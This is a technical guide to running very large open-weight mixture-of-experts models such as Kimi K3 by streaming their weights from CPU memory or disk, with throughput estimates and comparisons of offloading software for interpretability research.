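# Offloading model weights to CPU memory or disk to study very large language models on small hardware

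## What offloading is and which models call for it

Offloading is a way to run a language model that is too large for the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) doing the arithmetic. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay in the computer's ordinary memory or on a disk, and the software uses them from there. With enough disk space, a single workstation can run a model designed for a rack of servers, and a researcher can read and change the model's internal computations. Offloading makes the model slower, often much slower.

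### How a model uses its weights

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often sixty to a hundred in the largest models. Each layer consists mostly of large weight matrices, which it multiplies with the vectors. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A forward pass is one computation from input tokens to output probabilities, and activations are the vectors the model computes along the way.

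Offloading is possible because a model's layers run in order. While layer 40 is running, the weights of layer 41 can be in CPU memory or on disk, as long as they reach the GPU before layer 41 starts. The GPU therefore needs room for little more than the current layer's weights and the activations.

In practice, offloaded weights go to CPU memory (RAM) or disk. CPU memory is larger and cheaper per gigabyte than GPU memory but has lower bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a memory, disk or link can deliver. Disk is larger and cheaper still, and its bandwidth is lower again. For example, the server that Microsoft's DeepSpeed team used for the tests in *ZeRO-Inference* had 32 GB of GPU memory, 1.5 TB of CPU memory and 30 TB of solid-state disk.

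Offloading takes two main forms. Weight streaming copies each layer's weights to the GPU, computes there, and frees the space for the next layer. Hybrid CPU-GPU inference keeps some of the weights in CPU memory and uses the CPU to compute with them, so only the activations, which are much smaller, move between the CPU and GPU.

How much either form of offloading slows the model depends on whether it is reading or writing text. When reading, the model processes all the tokens together in one forward pass, a phase called prefill. When writing, a phase called decode, it generates one token at a time, with a separate forward pass for each, because each new token depends on the one before. During decode, the KV cache stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again at every step.

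If the weights have to come from a disk, loading every layer once, in order, takes about as long for ten tokens as for ten thousand, until the arithmetic itself becomes the bottleneck. The model can therefore read a thousand-token document in one pass through the layers, but it needs a thousand successive passes to write a thousand-token answer. Most of what follows about which experiments remain practical comes from this difference.

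### How large the models are

The largest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are now mixture-of-experts models. Most of their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. The total number of parameters, or weights, therefore determines how much storage the model needs, while the number of active parameters, those used to process a single token, determines how much arithmetic each token requires.

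Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, is the extreme case. Moonshot announced it in July 2026 as the world's largest open-weight model, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters, 104 billion active parameters and 93 layers. In all but one layer, the router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and two more experts process every token.

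The files total about 1.56 TB (1.42 TiB), and the published dimensions imply that most of this is routed experts. Each routed expert has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts hold 2.72 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. Moonshot stores weights in MXFP4, which uses 4 bits per number plus an 8-bit scale shared by each group of 32 numbers, for an average of 4.25 bits. The experts therefore take up 1.45 TB. If the remaining 55 billion or so parameters are stored at 16 bits, they add 0.11 TB, which brings the total to 1.56 TB.

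A single GPU that a university group or an individual might own has 24 to 96 GB of memory, so K3 is 16 to 65 times too large for it. Weight streaming is practical because one layer is only about 17 GB, which fits even on the 24 GB card if the software keeps the weights in their packed form.

The low active count mostly doesn't solve the problem, because different tokens go to different experts. If K3's router spread its choices evenly, a text of 256 tokens would use about 99% of the experts in each layer (1 − (1 − 16/896)^256). Real routers are less even, so the true share will be lower, but running a text of ordinary length through K3 will probably still require loading most of the model. Using only some of the experts reduces loading by much only when the model handles very few tokens at once, as in decoding a single answer.

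Two other current models are smaller than K3 but still far too large for a single card. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, the flagship of the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, citing the published configuration, lists 384 routed experts per layer, of which 6 are used for each token. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has 1.05 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active, according to the company's *Mistral Large 4*. Some accounts put the active figure at 52 billion; Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, attributes the difference to whether the embedding and output layers are counted.

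| Model | Weights published | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts per token | Size of the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 of 896 | 1.56 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 (preview), August 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 6 of 384 | about 0.9 TB (estimate from its 4-bit experts) |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 4 of 128 | 1.1 TB at 8 bits |

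Offloading depends on a model's size in bytes rather than its parameter count. Mistral's model has a third fewer parameters than DeepSeek's but takes up more space, because its parameters are stored with about twice as many bits each.

K3 still appears to be the largest open-weight model in early December 2026. Constantin (2026), in *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it*, reported that MiniMax, another Chinese company, planned to open-source a 2.7-trillion-parameter model as early as the third quarter. That was the nearest planned rival, and it would have been slightly smaller than K3. The American releases are smaller. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026), in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, the two largest in the first seven months of 2026 were Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, at 952 billion parameters, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, at 561 billion.

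People usually shrink a model that does not fit by quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer bits. *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from Unsloth, which makes tools for running models locally, offers a quantised version of about 223 GB, a fifth of the original size. By Unsloth's own measure, this version keeps 91% of the original's top-1 accuracy, a score based on the single most probable next token. That may be fine for a coding assistant, but it is awkward for studying what Mistral Large 4 computes internally, because the quantised model is somewhat different from the original. It is also still too large for one card. Quantisation saves less memory on K3, because Moonshot already trained it to work at four bits. Offloading changes where the weights are stored but not their values.

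### Why a researcher wants the weights at all

Offloading is the wrong tool for many studies. A study that needs only the model's answers can get them faster, and probably for less money, from the maker's API (a paid service that takes prompts and returns text). Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists output at $15 per million tokens, so ten thousand answers of a thousand tokens each would cost $150, plus a smaller charge for input. For anyone who wants to serve K3 themselves, the announcement recommends 64 or more closely linked accelerators.

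An API returns text and, from some providers, the probabilities of a few likely tokens, but not the model's activations. A researcher needs those activations to study whether a model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones, regardless of what it writes.

Gradients are also unavailable. A gradient measures how quickly an output, such as the probability of a particular answer, changes in response to a small change in each activation or weight. Researchers use gradients to find which parts of a model matter for a given behaviour without testing each part separately, and to train small additions to the model.

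Recording activations can show that an internal pattern accompanies a behaviour, but not that the pattern helps cause it. To show that, a researcher has to intervene by deleting, replacing or adding to the pattern in the middle of a forward pass and checking whether the output changes. Holding the weights also gives full control over the input. Moonshot AI says that K3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, is always on, but someone running the model locally can feed it any sequence of tokens, including one that skips the reasoning.

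The last reason, probably an underrated one, is that local weights stay fixed, while providers change hosted models, sometimes without renaming them. DeepSeek replaced the April preview of V4-Pro with a production version in August, and the model's score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, rose from 37.7% to 42.7%, according to figures collected by SemiAnalysis. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three more weeks of training between the preview and the release of the weights raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, from 28% to 41%. If a researcher ran half of an experiment through the API before such a change and half after it, the results would come from two different models.

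Providers can also withdraw hosted models. Mistral marked its previous flagship as deprecated on 31 October 2026, less than eleven months after release, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025), and told users to move to Large 4. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them, but users of closed models don't have that option. In June 2026 the US government abruptly forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Access came back on 1 July, as Lawfare recounted in October, but any experiment using the models had to stop until then.

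A researcher could instead study a model that fits in the GPU's memory, and most people choose small models. Among models whose size is known, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for open models, and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1%, 华尔街见闻 reported. A small model also needs fewer resources of every kind. But somebody has to run at least a few experiments on a large model to learn whether a finding carries over to the largest ones.

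### Where the technique came from

Offloading began as a way to train models. Training takes several times more memory than running the finished model, and DeepSpeed's ZeRO-Infinity spread that load over GPU memory, CPU memory and solid-state disks. In 2022 the same team adapted the method to run finished models with ZeRO-Inference, which streams the weights into the GPU layer by layer. Their example was the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing, which otherwise needed at least 40 GPUs of 40 GB each. Streaming cut its GPU memory use from 1 TB to 10 GB. By DeepSpeed's calculation, a single 32 GB GPU with enough disk space could run models of up to 15 trillion parameters, more than five times the size of K3. In 2023 Ying Sheng and colleagues introduced FlexGen to get as many tokens per second as possible out of one GPU.

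Before building a study on offloading, researchers need to test whether a model produces exactly the same activations with offloading as without it. Moving weights does not change their values, but software that moves them often also changes their format or the order of the arithmetic, which can alter the activations.

How much offloading reduces throughput, the number of tokens per second summed over all the inputs in a batch, depends heavily on how many tokens share each load of the weights. The other claim, that offloading reduces throughput by orders of magnitude, is plausible for someone waiting on a single answer. But the DeepSpeed team got 43 tokens per second from OPT-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, on one GPU too small to hold it. They kept every weight in CPU memory and used the freed GPU memory for a larger batch of inputs. When they kept part of the model on the GPU instead,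 throughput fell.

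## Estimating how long one run through the weights takes

Streaming a model's weights to a GPU takes time, and so does computing with them. A researcher can estimate both times from a few published numbers before buying hardware or writing code.

The transfer time is the number of bytes to read divided by the bandwidth of the slowest link they cross. The computing time is the number of arithmetic operations divided by the number the GPU completes per second. Each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass needs about 2 × active parameters × tokens operations. For example, GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, so the rule gives 7.5 trillion operations for one layer and 2,048 tokens, close to DeepSpeed's figure of about 7 trillion. The rule leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which can become significant in very long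 texts.

Good offloading software fetches the next layer while the GPU is still computing the current one. The two jobs then run side by side, and the slower one sets the pace:

time ≈ max( bytes read ÷ bandwidth, 2 × active parameters × tokens ÷ operations per second )

Sugiura, Tokusashi and Matsutani (2026), in *Layer-wise CPU-GPU Scheduling for LLM Inference on Memory-Limited Consumer GPUs*, derived the same form for a single decoding step, assuming that transfers and computation overlap fully. On their desktop computer, however, their scheduler overlapped 99.6% of the transfer time with computation for OPT-30B but almost none of it for Llama2-70B, which strained the machine's memory and made the timings unstable. Without any overlap, the total is the sum of the transfer and computation times, which is at most twice the larger of the two, so poor overlap alone can't make the estimate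 wrong by more than a factor of two. A wrong bandwidth figure can cause a much larger error.

### How fast the weights arrive

PCIe is the standard connection between a GPU and the rest of the computer, and a graphics card normally uses 16 lanes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 32 GB/s in each direction for PCIe 4 and 64 GB/s for PCIe 5. Actual copies are slower than these specifications. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports 53 GB/s on a PCIe 5 server with an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. If PCIe 4 fell short by a similar proportion, it would reach about 27 GB/s.

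That 53 GB/s also depends on pinned memory, which is CPU memory that the operating system won't move or write out to disk, so the GPU can copy from it directly. *Not All Thoughts Need HBM* (2026) reports only 15 GB/s from ordinary memory to a PCIe 5 desktop card. Sugiura and colleagues timed both kinds of memory on a PCIe 5 machine. One layer of OPT-30B, about 1.2 GB, took 28.2 milliseconds to copy from pinned memory (roughly 44 GB/s) and 79.8 milliseconds from ordinary memory (roughly 15 GB/s). Pinning is a software setting, and an experiment can take nearly three times as long without it.

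Disk speeds vary even more. Bambini's team planned to run Kimi K3 from an external solid-state drive whose nominal speed looked sufficient (*The WASTE inference engine*). They then wrote a benchmark that read expert-sized pieces from scattered positions, as their program would, and measured 0.94 GB/s on the external drive and 12.78 GB/s on the laptop's internal drive. The bottleneck was the USB circuit in the external drive's enclosure rather than the drive inside it.

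The CPU can read data from memory much faster than PCIe can transfer the data to the GPU. *CoX-MoE* (2026) gives about 300 GB/s for a server with DDR5, the current standard memory, which is roughly ten times the PCIe 4 rate. This gap is the main argument for hybrid CPU-GPU inference.

Nvidia's Grace Hopper machines avoid PCIe by putting a CPU and a GPU on one module with a faster link, rated at 450 GB/s each way. *Performant Automatic BLAS Offloading on Unified Memory Architecture* (2025) reports that the GPU can read CPU memory at over 400 GB/s. That is about a tenth of the speed of the GPU's own memory, according to *BOOST* (2026), and it is hard to reach in practice. Yang and Armour ran two offloaded models on such a machine for *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) and estimated that weights crossed the link at 180 to 330 GiB/s. Their machine had 480 GB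 of CPU memory, less than a third of what K3 needs.

| Path of the weights | Rated speed (GB/s) | Speed in use (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| External disk over USB to laptop memory | – | 0.94 |
| Internal laptop disk to memory | – | 12.8 |
| CPU memory to GPU, PCIe 4 | 32 | about 27 (estimate) |
| CPU memory to GPU, PCIe 5, ordinary memory | 64 | 15 |
| CPU memory to GPU, PCIe 5, pinned memory | 64 | 44–53 |
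| Server memory to its own CPU | about 300 | – |
| CPU memory to GPU, Grace Hopper | 450 | over 400 in tests, 190–350 estimated while running models |

### Full weight reads of current models

A full weight read loads every layer once, in order. Reading K3's 1.56 TB from a fast internal disk at 12.8 GB/s takes 1,560 ÷ 12.8 = 122 seconds. Reading it from CPU memory over PCIe 5, at about 50 GB/s, takes 31 seconds, provided the computer has more than 1.56 TB of memory. Reading it from the USB disk takes 28 minutes.

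The last column of the table gives the number of tokens at which the GPU, rather than the link, becomes the bottleneck. It assumes the link transfers 50 GB/s and the GPU performs 200 trillion operations per second.

| Model | USB disk, 0.94 GB/s | Internal disk, 12.8 GB/s | CPU memory, 50 GB/s | Break-even tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) | 28 min | 122 s | 31 s | 30,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (about 0.9 TB) | 16 min | 70 s | 18 s | 37,000 |
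| Mistral Large 4 (1.1 TB) | 20 min | 86 s | 22 s | 45,000 |

These times hold only if the software sends the weights in their packed form. If it expands K3's 4-bit weights to 16 bits before sending them, the GPU has to receive 5.6 TB, which takes 112 seconds instead of 31.

### When computation overtakes transfer

The break-even count comes from setting the two times in the formula equal:

break-even tokens = bytes read × operations per second ÷ (2 × active parameters × bandwidth)

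For K3, the break-even count is 1.56 × 10¹² × 200 × 10¹² ÷ (2 × 104 × 10⁹ × 50 × 10⁹), or 30,000 tokens. The assumed 200 trillion operations per second is about two thirds of the peak that *vExpert* (2026) lists for the A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU from 2020. Transfer from the internal disk is slower, which raises the break-even count to about 117,000 tokens.

Below the break-even count, extra tokens add almost no time to a pass. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about one second of computing and a text of 10,000 tokens needs about ten, but either pass takes 31 seconds because the weights take that long to reach the GPU.

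The tokens can come from many texts, so thirty documents of 1,000 tokens each can share one full read of the weights and take about as long as one document alone. Between layers, K3 represents each token by a vector of 7,168 numbers, so all 30,000 tokens take up only 0.43 GB at 16 bits. Computing a layer takes more memory than that, but the software can pass the tokens through in smaller groups while the layer's weights stay on the GPU.

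Mixture-of-experts models have unusually high break-even token counts. A conventional model stored at 16 bits reads two bytes for each parameter it uses on a token, and would break even at 4,000 tokens at the same speeds. K3 reads 15 bytes per active parameter because most of the weights it loads apply to only some of the tokens.

With newer GPUs, even more tokens can share a run. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) puts the effective computing speed of Nvidia's B200 at 2.5 times that of the H100, and both can use the same PCIe 5 link. Buying the B200 would therefore barely shorten K3's 31-second run, but each run could process about 2.5 times as many tokens in that time.

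### How many experts a text needs

The estimates so far are based on reading the whole model in every pass, but a single token uses only 16 of the 896 experts in each of K3's 92 layers with experts. That is 1,472 experts, or about 26 GB.

Suppose the router chose evenly and independently for each token. A given expert would then go unused by one token with probability 1 − 16/896, and by all N tokens with that probability raised to the power N. The expected share of experts in use is therefore:

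share = 1 − (1 − 16/896)^N

This gives 25% for 16 tokens, 68% for 64 and 99.6% for 300.

*TriMoE* (2026) describes expert use during decoding as highly skewed. Neighbouring tokens also often have related meanings, which probably leads them to similar experts. The developers of WASTE, an engine that runs K3 on a laptop by reading experts from its disk, found that processing a 16-token prompt all at once took 2.35 times fewer reads than processing it one token at a time. With uniform routing on K3, the reduction would be only 1.14 times. This comparison is rough because the developers don't make clear whether they measured K3 or a smaller model that WASTE also runs. Still, uniform routing looks like a pessimistic assumption for short texts. For a text of several hundred tokens, a full read of the weights remains the safe figure to plan with.

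Sparse routing helps more when the model generates a single answer, but K3's other weights, about 55 billion parameters that every token uses, limit the gain. If they take up 110 GB and don't fit on the GPU, each new token requires 26 + 110 = 136 GB of transfers, or 2.7 seconds at 50 GB/s. A 1,000-token answer then takes 45 minutes. Software that streams whole layers, whichever experts the router picks, would read all the weights 1,000 times, which would take almost nine hours. Reading a 1,000-token text takes 31 seconds with either kind of software.

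Generating many answers at once spreads the loading time across them, since one token from each answer can use the same loaded weights. But with more answers in progress, each decoding step also needs more of the experts. Using the same uniform-routing approximation, Yang and Armour estimated that each step in their two models would use 27 to 97% of the experts with 14 to 131 requests in progress. With a large batch, each step therefore takes almost as long as reading all the weights, and it produces one new token per answer.

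### Two tests on laptops

The formula predicts that an offloaded model will process input text far faster than it generates new text. Measurements from two laptop projects seem to conflict on this.

*DeepInfer-Mac* (Li, 2026) ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with about 750 billion parameters, on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. Li compressed the weights to 338 GiB and kept most of them on the internal disk. The laptop processed a 3,764-token prompt in 309 seconds, about 12 tokens per second, but generated only 0.21 to 0.72 tokens per second. Processing the prompt was 17 to 58 times faster per token than generating text.

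Li's shorter prompts show where the time went:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Time to first output token | Tokens read per second |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 65.0 s | 0.3 |
| 25 | 28.2 s | 0.9 |
| 27 | 26.6 s | 1.0 |
| 971 | 145.1 s | 6.7 |
| 3,764 | 309.0 s | 12.2 |

The longest prompt had 150 times as many tokens as the 25-token one but took only 11 times as long. It had 2,793 more tokens than the 971-token prompt and took 164 seconds longer, or 0.06 seconds per extra token. If that rate also held for the 971-token prompt, about 88 seconds of its time didn't depend on length. Reading all 224 GB of the model's routed experts in 88 seconds would require 2.5 GB/s. That is plausible for this laptop because it read experts at the same rate in Li's fastest decoding test, which generated 1.11 tokens per second and read 2.12 GiB of experts for each. This is only a consistency check, since two long prompts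 are too few to show that time increases linearly with length, and other programs were running at the time. It suggests that a full read of the experts accounts for much of the wait on the 971-token prompt, and that computation accounts for most of the wait on the longest.

WASTE showed a much smaller gain, with reading a prompt only about 1.5 times faster than generating text. In July 2026, its developers ran K3 on a 64 GB MacBook Pro, with the experts compressed to about 3 bits per weight, and it generated 0.32 to 0.34 tokens per second. Their figures for reading a prompt were 0.47 tokens per second in chunks of 64 tokens and 0.29 one token at a time, as quoted in an automated code review that a user posted on the discussion page for Moonshot AI's K3.

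Chunk size explains part of the difference. WASTE sends 64 tokens through all the layers before starting on the next 64, so a 3,764-token prompt would need 59 passes. With uniform routing, each pass would use 68% of the experts, and sharing them among 64 tokens would reduce the reads per token by a factor of only 1.7. DeepInfer-Mac processes many more tokens together at each layer, so each expert it loads is used for more tokens.

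Computation is probably the larger part. WASTE computes on the CPU, and the same review gives the share of time that expert reads took: 53.5% when writing and 37.6% when reading a prompt in chunks. Combined with the speeds, these shares give the following times per token:

| WASTE, July 2026 | Reading experts from disk | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1.6 s | 1.4 s | 3.0 s |
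| Reading in 64-token chunks | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 2.1 s |

Chunking halved the disk time per token and left the rest almost unchanged. Even if disk reads had taken no time, WASTE would still have needed about 1.3 seconds to process each token. DeepInfer-Mac, which computes on the laptop's GPU and runs a model with about a sixth as many active parameters, took 0.08 seconds per token on its longest prompt, including disk reads.

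At 1.3 seconds of computing per token, WASTE performed about 160 billion useful operations per second, over a thousand times fewer than the 200 trillion assumed for a GPU. Reading its whole compressed model from disk takes about 80 seconds, so its break-even count was around 60 tokens. That is roughly the size of one chunk, so larger chunks would have gained little. Extra tokens in a full weight read add little time only when the processor can do the arithmetic much faster than the weights arrive.

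By August, WASTE had become faster and been renamed WARP. The project's page, *WARP*, gives 0.45 to 0.62 tokens per second for writing text, so the 1.5-fold gain applies only to the July version. One change was to start reading the next layer's likely experts while the current layer is still computing. If July's two times for writing a token had overlapped perfectly, each token would have taken only the longer time, 1.6 seconds, which gives about 0.6 tokens per second. This agrees with the newer speeds partly by luck, because the engine also found more of the experts it needed already in memory.

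Bambini's original forecast for K3 was 1 to 1.5 tokens per second, which was three to five times too high. He attributes the error to underestimating the weights that have to stay in memory, the resulting loss of cache space, and the computation. The safest check on a new machine is to time a prompt of about 500 tokens and another of about 5,000. If both take nearly the same time, weight transfer still determines the run time, and the prompt can grow to the break-even count while adding almost no time.

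## Choosing where the weights sit and which processor computes

Offloading programs differ mainly in where they keep the weights (CPU memory or disk) and which processor does the multiplication. The best combination for processing a fixed text is often not the best for generating a new one, so a setup known for fast chat may be a poor choice for collecting activations.

### Streaming the weights to the GPU

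The easiest place to start is Accelerate, a Hugging Face library that works with the company's Transformers library. Adding `device_map="auto"` to the loading command turns it on, and the sample code on Moonshot AI's page for K3 already includes this argument. Accelerate puts as many layers as fit on the GPU, puts the next ones in CPU memory and leaves the rest on disk. It copies each offloaded layer to the GPU just before that layer runs. The model is otherwise an ordinary program in PyTorch, the framework most researchers use, so they can attach hooks, which are pieces of code that record or change a layer's activations during a forward pass.

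Accelerate alternates between copying weights and computing. Sugiura and colleagues profiled it with OPT-30B on a desktop with an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory. Copying took 86 to 98% of the time when the model processed a single prompt and 98% when it generated text, so overlapping copying with computation would have saved at most 2% of the generation time. Near the break-even token count, however, overlapping them can halve the run time.

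Sugiura's team wrote a scheduler that ran the same model 3.5 times faster than Accelerate. Pinned memory probably explains much of that gain, since it alone made their copies 2.8 times faster. Checking whether the weights are in pinned memory is therefore worthwhile before replacing Accelerate with something more complicated.

ZeRO-Inference keeps no weights permanently on the GPU and fetches each layer before it is needed. DeepSpeed tested this prefetching on texts of under 50 tokens. It brought no improvement with the weights in CPU memory, because the GPU had too little computation to keep it busy while the next layer transferred. With the weights on disk, it raised throughput by 13 to 21%, because one layer could be read into CPU memory while an earlier one was copied to the GPU. With prefetching, OPT-30B generated 30 tokens per second from disk, compared with 43 from CPU memory.

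Those speeds depend on large batches of very short texts. DeepSpeed used prompts of four tokens and answers of ten. When Sheng, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *High-throughput Generative Inference of Large Language Models with a Single GPU*, ran ZeRO-Inference on the same model with prompts of 512 tokens, it produced 0.60 tokens per second, about one-seventieth of DeepSpeed's figure. The main reason is probably the KV cache, which ZeRO-Inference kept on the GPU. A longer text needs a larger cache, so fewer texts fit in a batch and fewer share each load of the weights. The 2023 test also used a GPU with half as much memory and, unlike DeepSpeed's, counted the time spent reading the prompt.

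ZeRO-Inference also performs poorly when processing one text at a time. In the desktop tests, it was about 1.8 times slower than Accelerate, which could keep part of OPT-30B on the GPU. It ran out of memory on two larger models, with 66 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSpeed recommends other software for small batches.

#### One layer, many batches

FlexGen, built by Sheng and colleagues, loads a layer and runs several batches through it before loading the next. Accelerate and ZeRO-Inference instead take one batch through every layer and generate all of its tokens before starting the next batch, so every batch needs its own loads of the whole model. FlexGen keeps the activations and KV caches of the waiting batches in CPU memory or on disk. Because this storage is limited, it works on a block of batches at a time. Sheng and colleagues proved that this schedule moves at most twice as much data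 as the best possible one.

FlexGen was tested in 2023 on OPT-175B, whose weights take up 325 GB, using a machine with a 16 GB Nvidia T4, 208 GB of CPU memory and a disk that read about 2 GB/s. Each prompt had 512 tokens and each answer had 32.

| System | Texts at once | Time for the whole block | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate and ZeRO-Inference | at most 2 | – | 0.01 |
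| FlexGen | 256 | about 12,000 s | 0.69 |
| FlexGen, weights and cache compressed to 4 bits | 144 | about 4,000 s | 1.12 |

FlexGen's throughput was 69 times that of competing systems without compression and over 100 times with it, although the first answers took one to three hours. Most of the gain came from using the weights for several batches each time they were loaded. Throughput fell from 0.69 to 0.27 tokens per second when FlexGen used them for one batch of 32 texts instead of eight batches, but only to 0.59 when it stopped copying and computing at the same time.

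FlexGen's timings also show that reading the KV cache can take longer than reading the weights. In a profiling run, generating the answers took 11,315 seconds, of which reading the cache took about 7,000 and reading weights about 3,000. For 512 texts of this length, the cache would take up 1.2 TB, nearly four times the size of OPT-175B. FlexGen can reduce this traffic by using the CPU, close to where the cache is stored, to compute attention, the part of a layer in which each token draws on earlier ones.

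A study that only runs the model on fixed texts avoids most of this problem. Because the model generates no new tokens, the system can discard each layer's KV cache once that layer has finished and keep only the activations for the next layer. In the same profiling run, FlexGen processed the 256 prompts (131,072 tokens) in 2,711 seconds, or 48 tokens per second, nearly 70 times its generation speed.

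Sheng and colleagues tested only OPT models, which are now old and small, but a researcher can reuse the schedule with any model by hand-writing an outer loop over layers and an inner loop over batches of text. Running thirty documents through each layer before moving to the next requires only one full read of K3's weights, which takes 31 seconds from CPU memory. A script that calls K3 separately for each document reads all the weights thirty times, which takes about 15 minutes.

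The same mistake can occur within a single long text. To save GPU memory, most software splits a long input into chunks and runs each one through the whole model in turn, so it reads the weights again for every chunk. *Norn* (Sugiura and Matsutani, 2026) instead sends all the chunks through one part of a layer before loading the next part. The paper compares both orders using a 14-billion-parameter model and a text of 64,000 tokens, split into chunks of about 1,000. On a desktop with an older PCIe 3 link, the usual order took 3.41 times as long as processing the text without chunks, while Norn's order took 0.93 times as long. On a PCIe 5 desktop, the figures were 1.29 and 1.02. Norn's order needs memory to hold the waiting activations, 1.24 GiB for a 32-billion-parameter model and a text of 128,000 tokens.

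#### Several GPUs

Adding GPUs helps only if they split the loading. If every GPU copies the full weights, the machine sends the same bytes several times, as *PipeMax* (2026) points out. ZeRO-Inference instead has each GPU fetch a different part of each layer over its own PCIe connection, and the GPUs then exchange the parts. This works well on servers with a fast direct link between the GPUs, which consumer cards usually lack.

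Without such a link, each GPU can take its own set of layers and pass only the activations to the next GPU. FlexGen did this on four single-GPU machines and generated 4.7 times as many tokens per second as on one, excluding the time to process the prompts. The speedup was more than fourfold because each machine stored less of the model, so it could use larger batches or avoid using its disk.

### Letting the CPU compute

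A CPU does far less arithmetic per second than a GPU, but it can read weights from its own memory several times faster than PCIe can send them to the GPU. Generating one token takes little arithmetic per weight, so the CPU often finishes before the weights could have reached the GPU. Processing a long prompt takes much more, because each weight is applied to every token, so the GPU is faster even with the transfer.

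Mixture-of-experts models suit this division of labour because each token uses only a few of the routed experts. The routed experts stay in CPU memory, while attention and the other weights that every token uses go on the GPU. For each layer, the GPU sends the tokens' vectors to the CPU, which computes the experts' outputs and sends them back.

KTransformers, an open-source project from China, made this arrangement popular with DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which have 671 billion parameters. According to KTransformers' *GPT-4/o1-level Local VSCode Copilot on a Desktop with only 24GB VRAM* (2025), a 4-bit version needs only 14 GB of GPU memory, plus 382 GB of CPU memory. The developers measured the following speeds with prompts of about 500 tokens:

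| Software and processors | Tokens read per second | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|
| KTransformers, one 32-core processor | 54 | 8.7 |
| KTransformers, two 32-core processors | 83 | 12.2 |
| llama.cpp, two 32-core processors | 10 | 4.5 |

The two-processor version stores critical weights twice, once next to each processor, and the developers ran it on a machine with 1 TB of memory. A later version used AMX, a set of matrix instructions in recent Intel processors, and processed prompts of about 2,000 tokens at 255 tokens per second. The developers' fastest runs reached 287 tokens per second for processing prompts and 16.8 for generating text, but they used six experts per token instead of the eight in DeepSeek's design. Those speeds don't apply to studies of the model itself, because skipping experts changes the computation.

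KTransformers replaces parts of the model as it loads. A configuration file gives a pattern that matches the names of the parts to replace, the class that replaces them, and the processor that runs each one. The layers therefore remain visible from Python, and hooks on a layer's input and output will probably work. The arithmetic inside the experts runs in compiled CPU code, which is harder to reach.

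llama.cpp, a widely used program written in C and C++, also lets users choose which layers or tensors (blocks of weights) stay in GPU memory. The CPU computes with the others. It runs on more kinds of hardware than KTransformers does, and the comparison above dates from early 2025 and comes from a competitor. Its main drawback for research is that it isn't built on PyTorch. It offers a callback, a function that it calls as it computes each tensor, and a programmer can use this to read activations, but existing interpretability code needs rewriting.

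llama.cpp's fixed placement can also make a short experiment needlessly slow. Users set a maximum context length, and the program reserves GPU memory for a KV cache of that size whether or not the text fills it. Sugiura and Matsutani measured the effect with Pipelined Sharding, a scheduler built on llama.cpp. When they raised the maximum from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, the same short job took 18.7 times as long per token, because the reserved space had pushed weights off the GPU. The remedy is to set the limit just above the longest text in the study.

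#### Streaming for the prompt, CPU for the answer

In *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a system that streams the experts to the GPU for long prompts and computes them on the CPU when generating text. They ran DeepSeek-R1 in its original 8-bit format, rather than a 4-bit conversion, on a machine with two AMD server processors, 1.15 TB of memory in 24 modules, and two RTX 5090 cards.

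With one card, the system processed prompts at up to 1,200 tokens per second and finished a 32,000-token prompt within 30 seconds. With both cards, it reached 1,800 tokens per second. It generated output at 21.5 tokens per second, and at 22.4 with Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model with about 1 trillion parameters.

For prompts of up to about 4,000 tokens, however, Wang and colleagues also process the prompt on the CPU. According to the time formula, this can be faster because streaming R1's 8-bit weights, about 671 GB, over PCIe 5 at 50 GB/s takes 13 seconds no matter how short the prompt is. The CPU avoids this fixed delay, but its time grows with every token. A researcher with a single short prompt may therefore get the activations sooner from the CPU. For hundreds of prompts, it is better to combine them and stream the weights.

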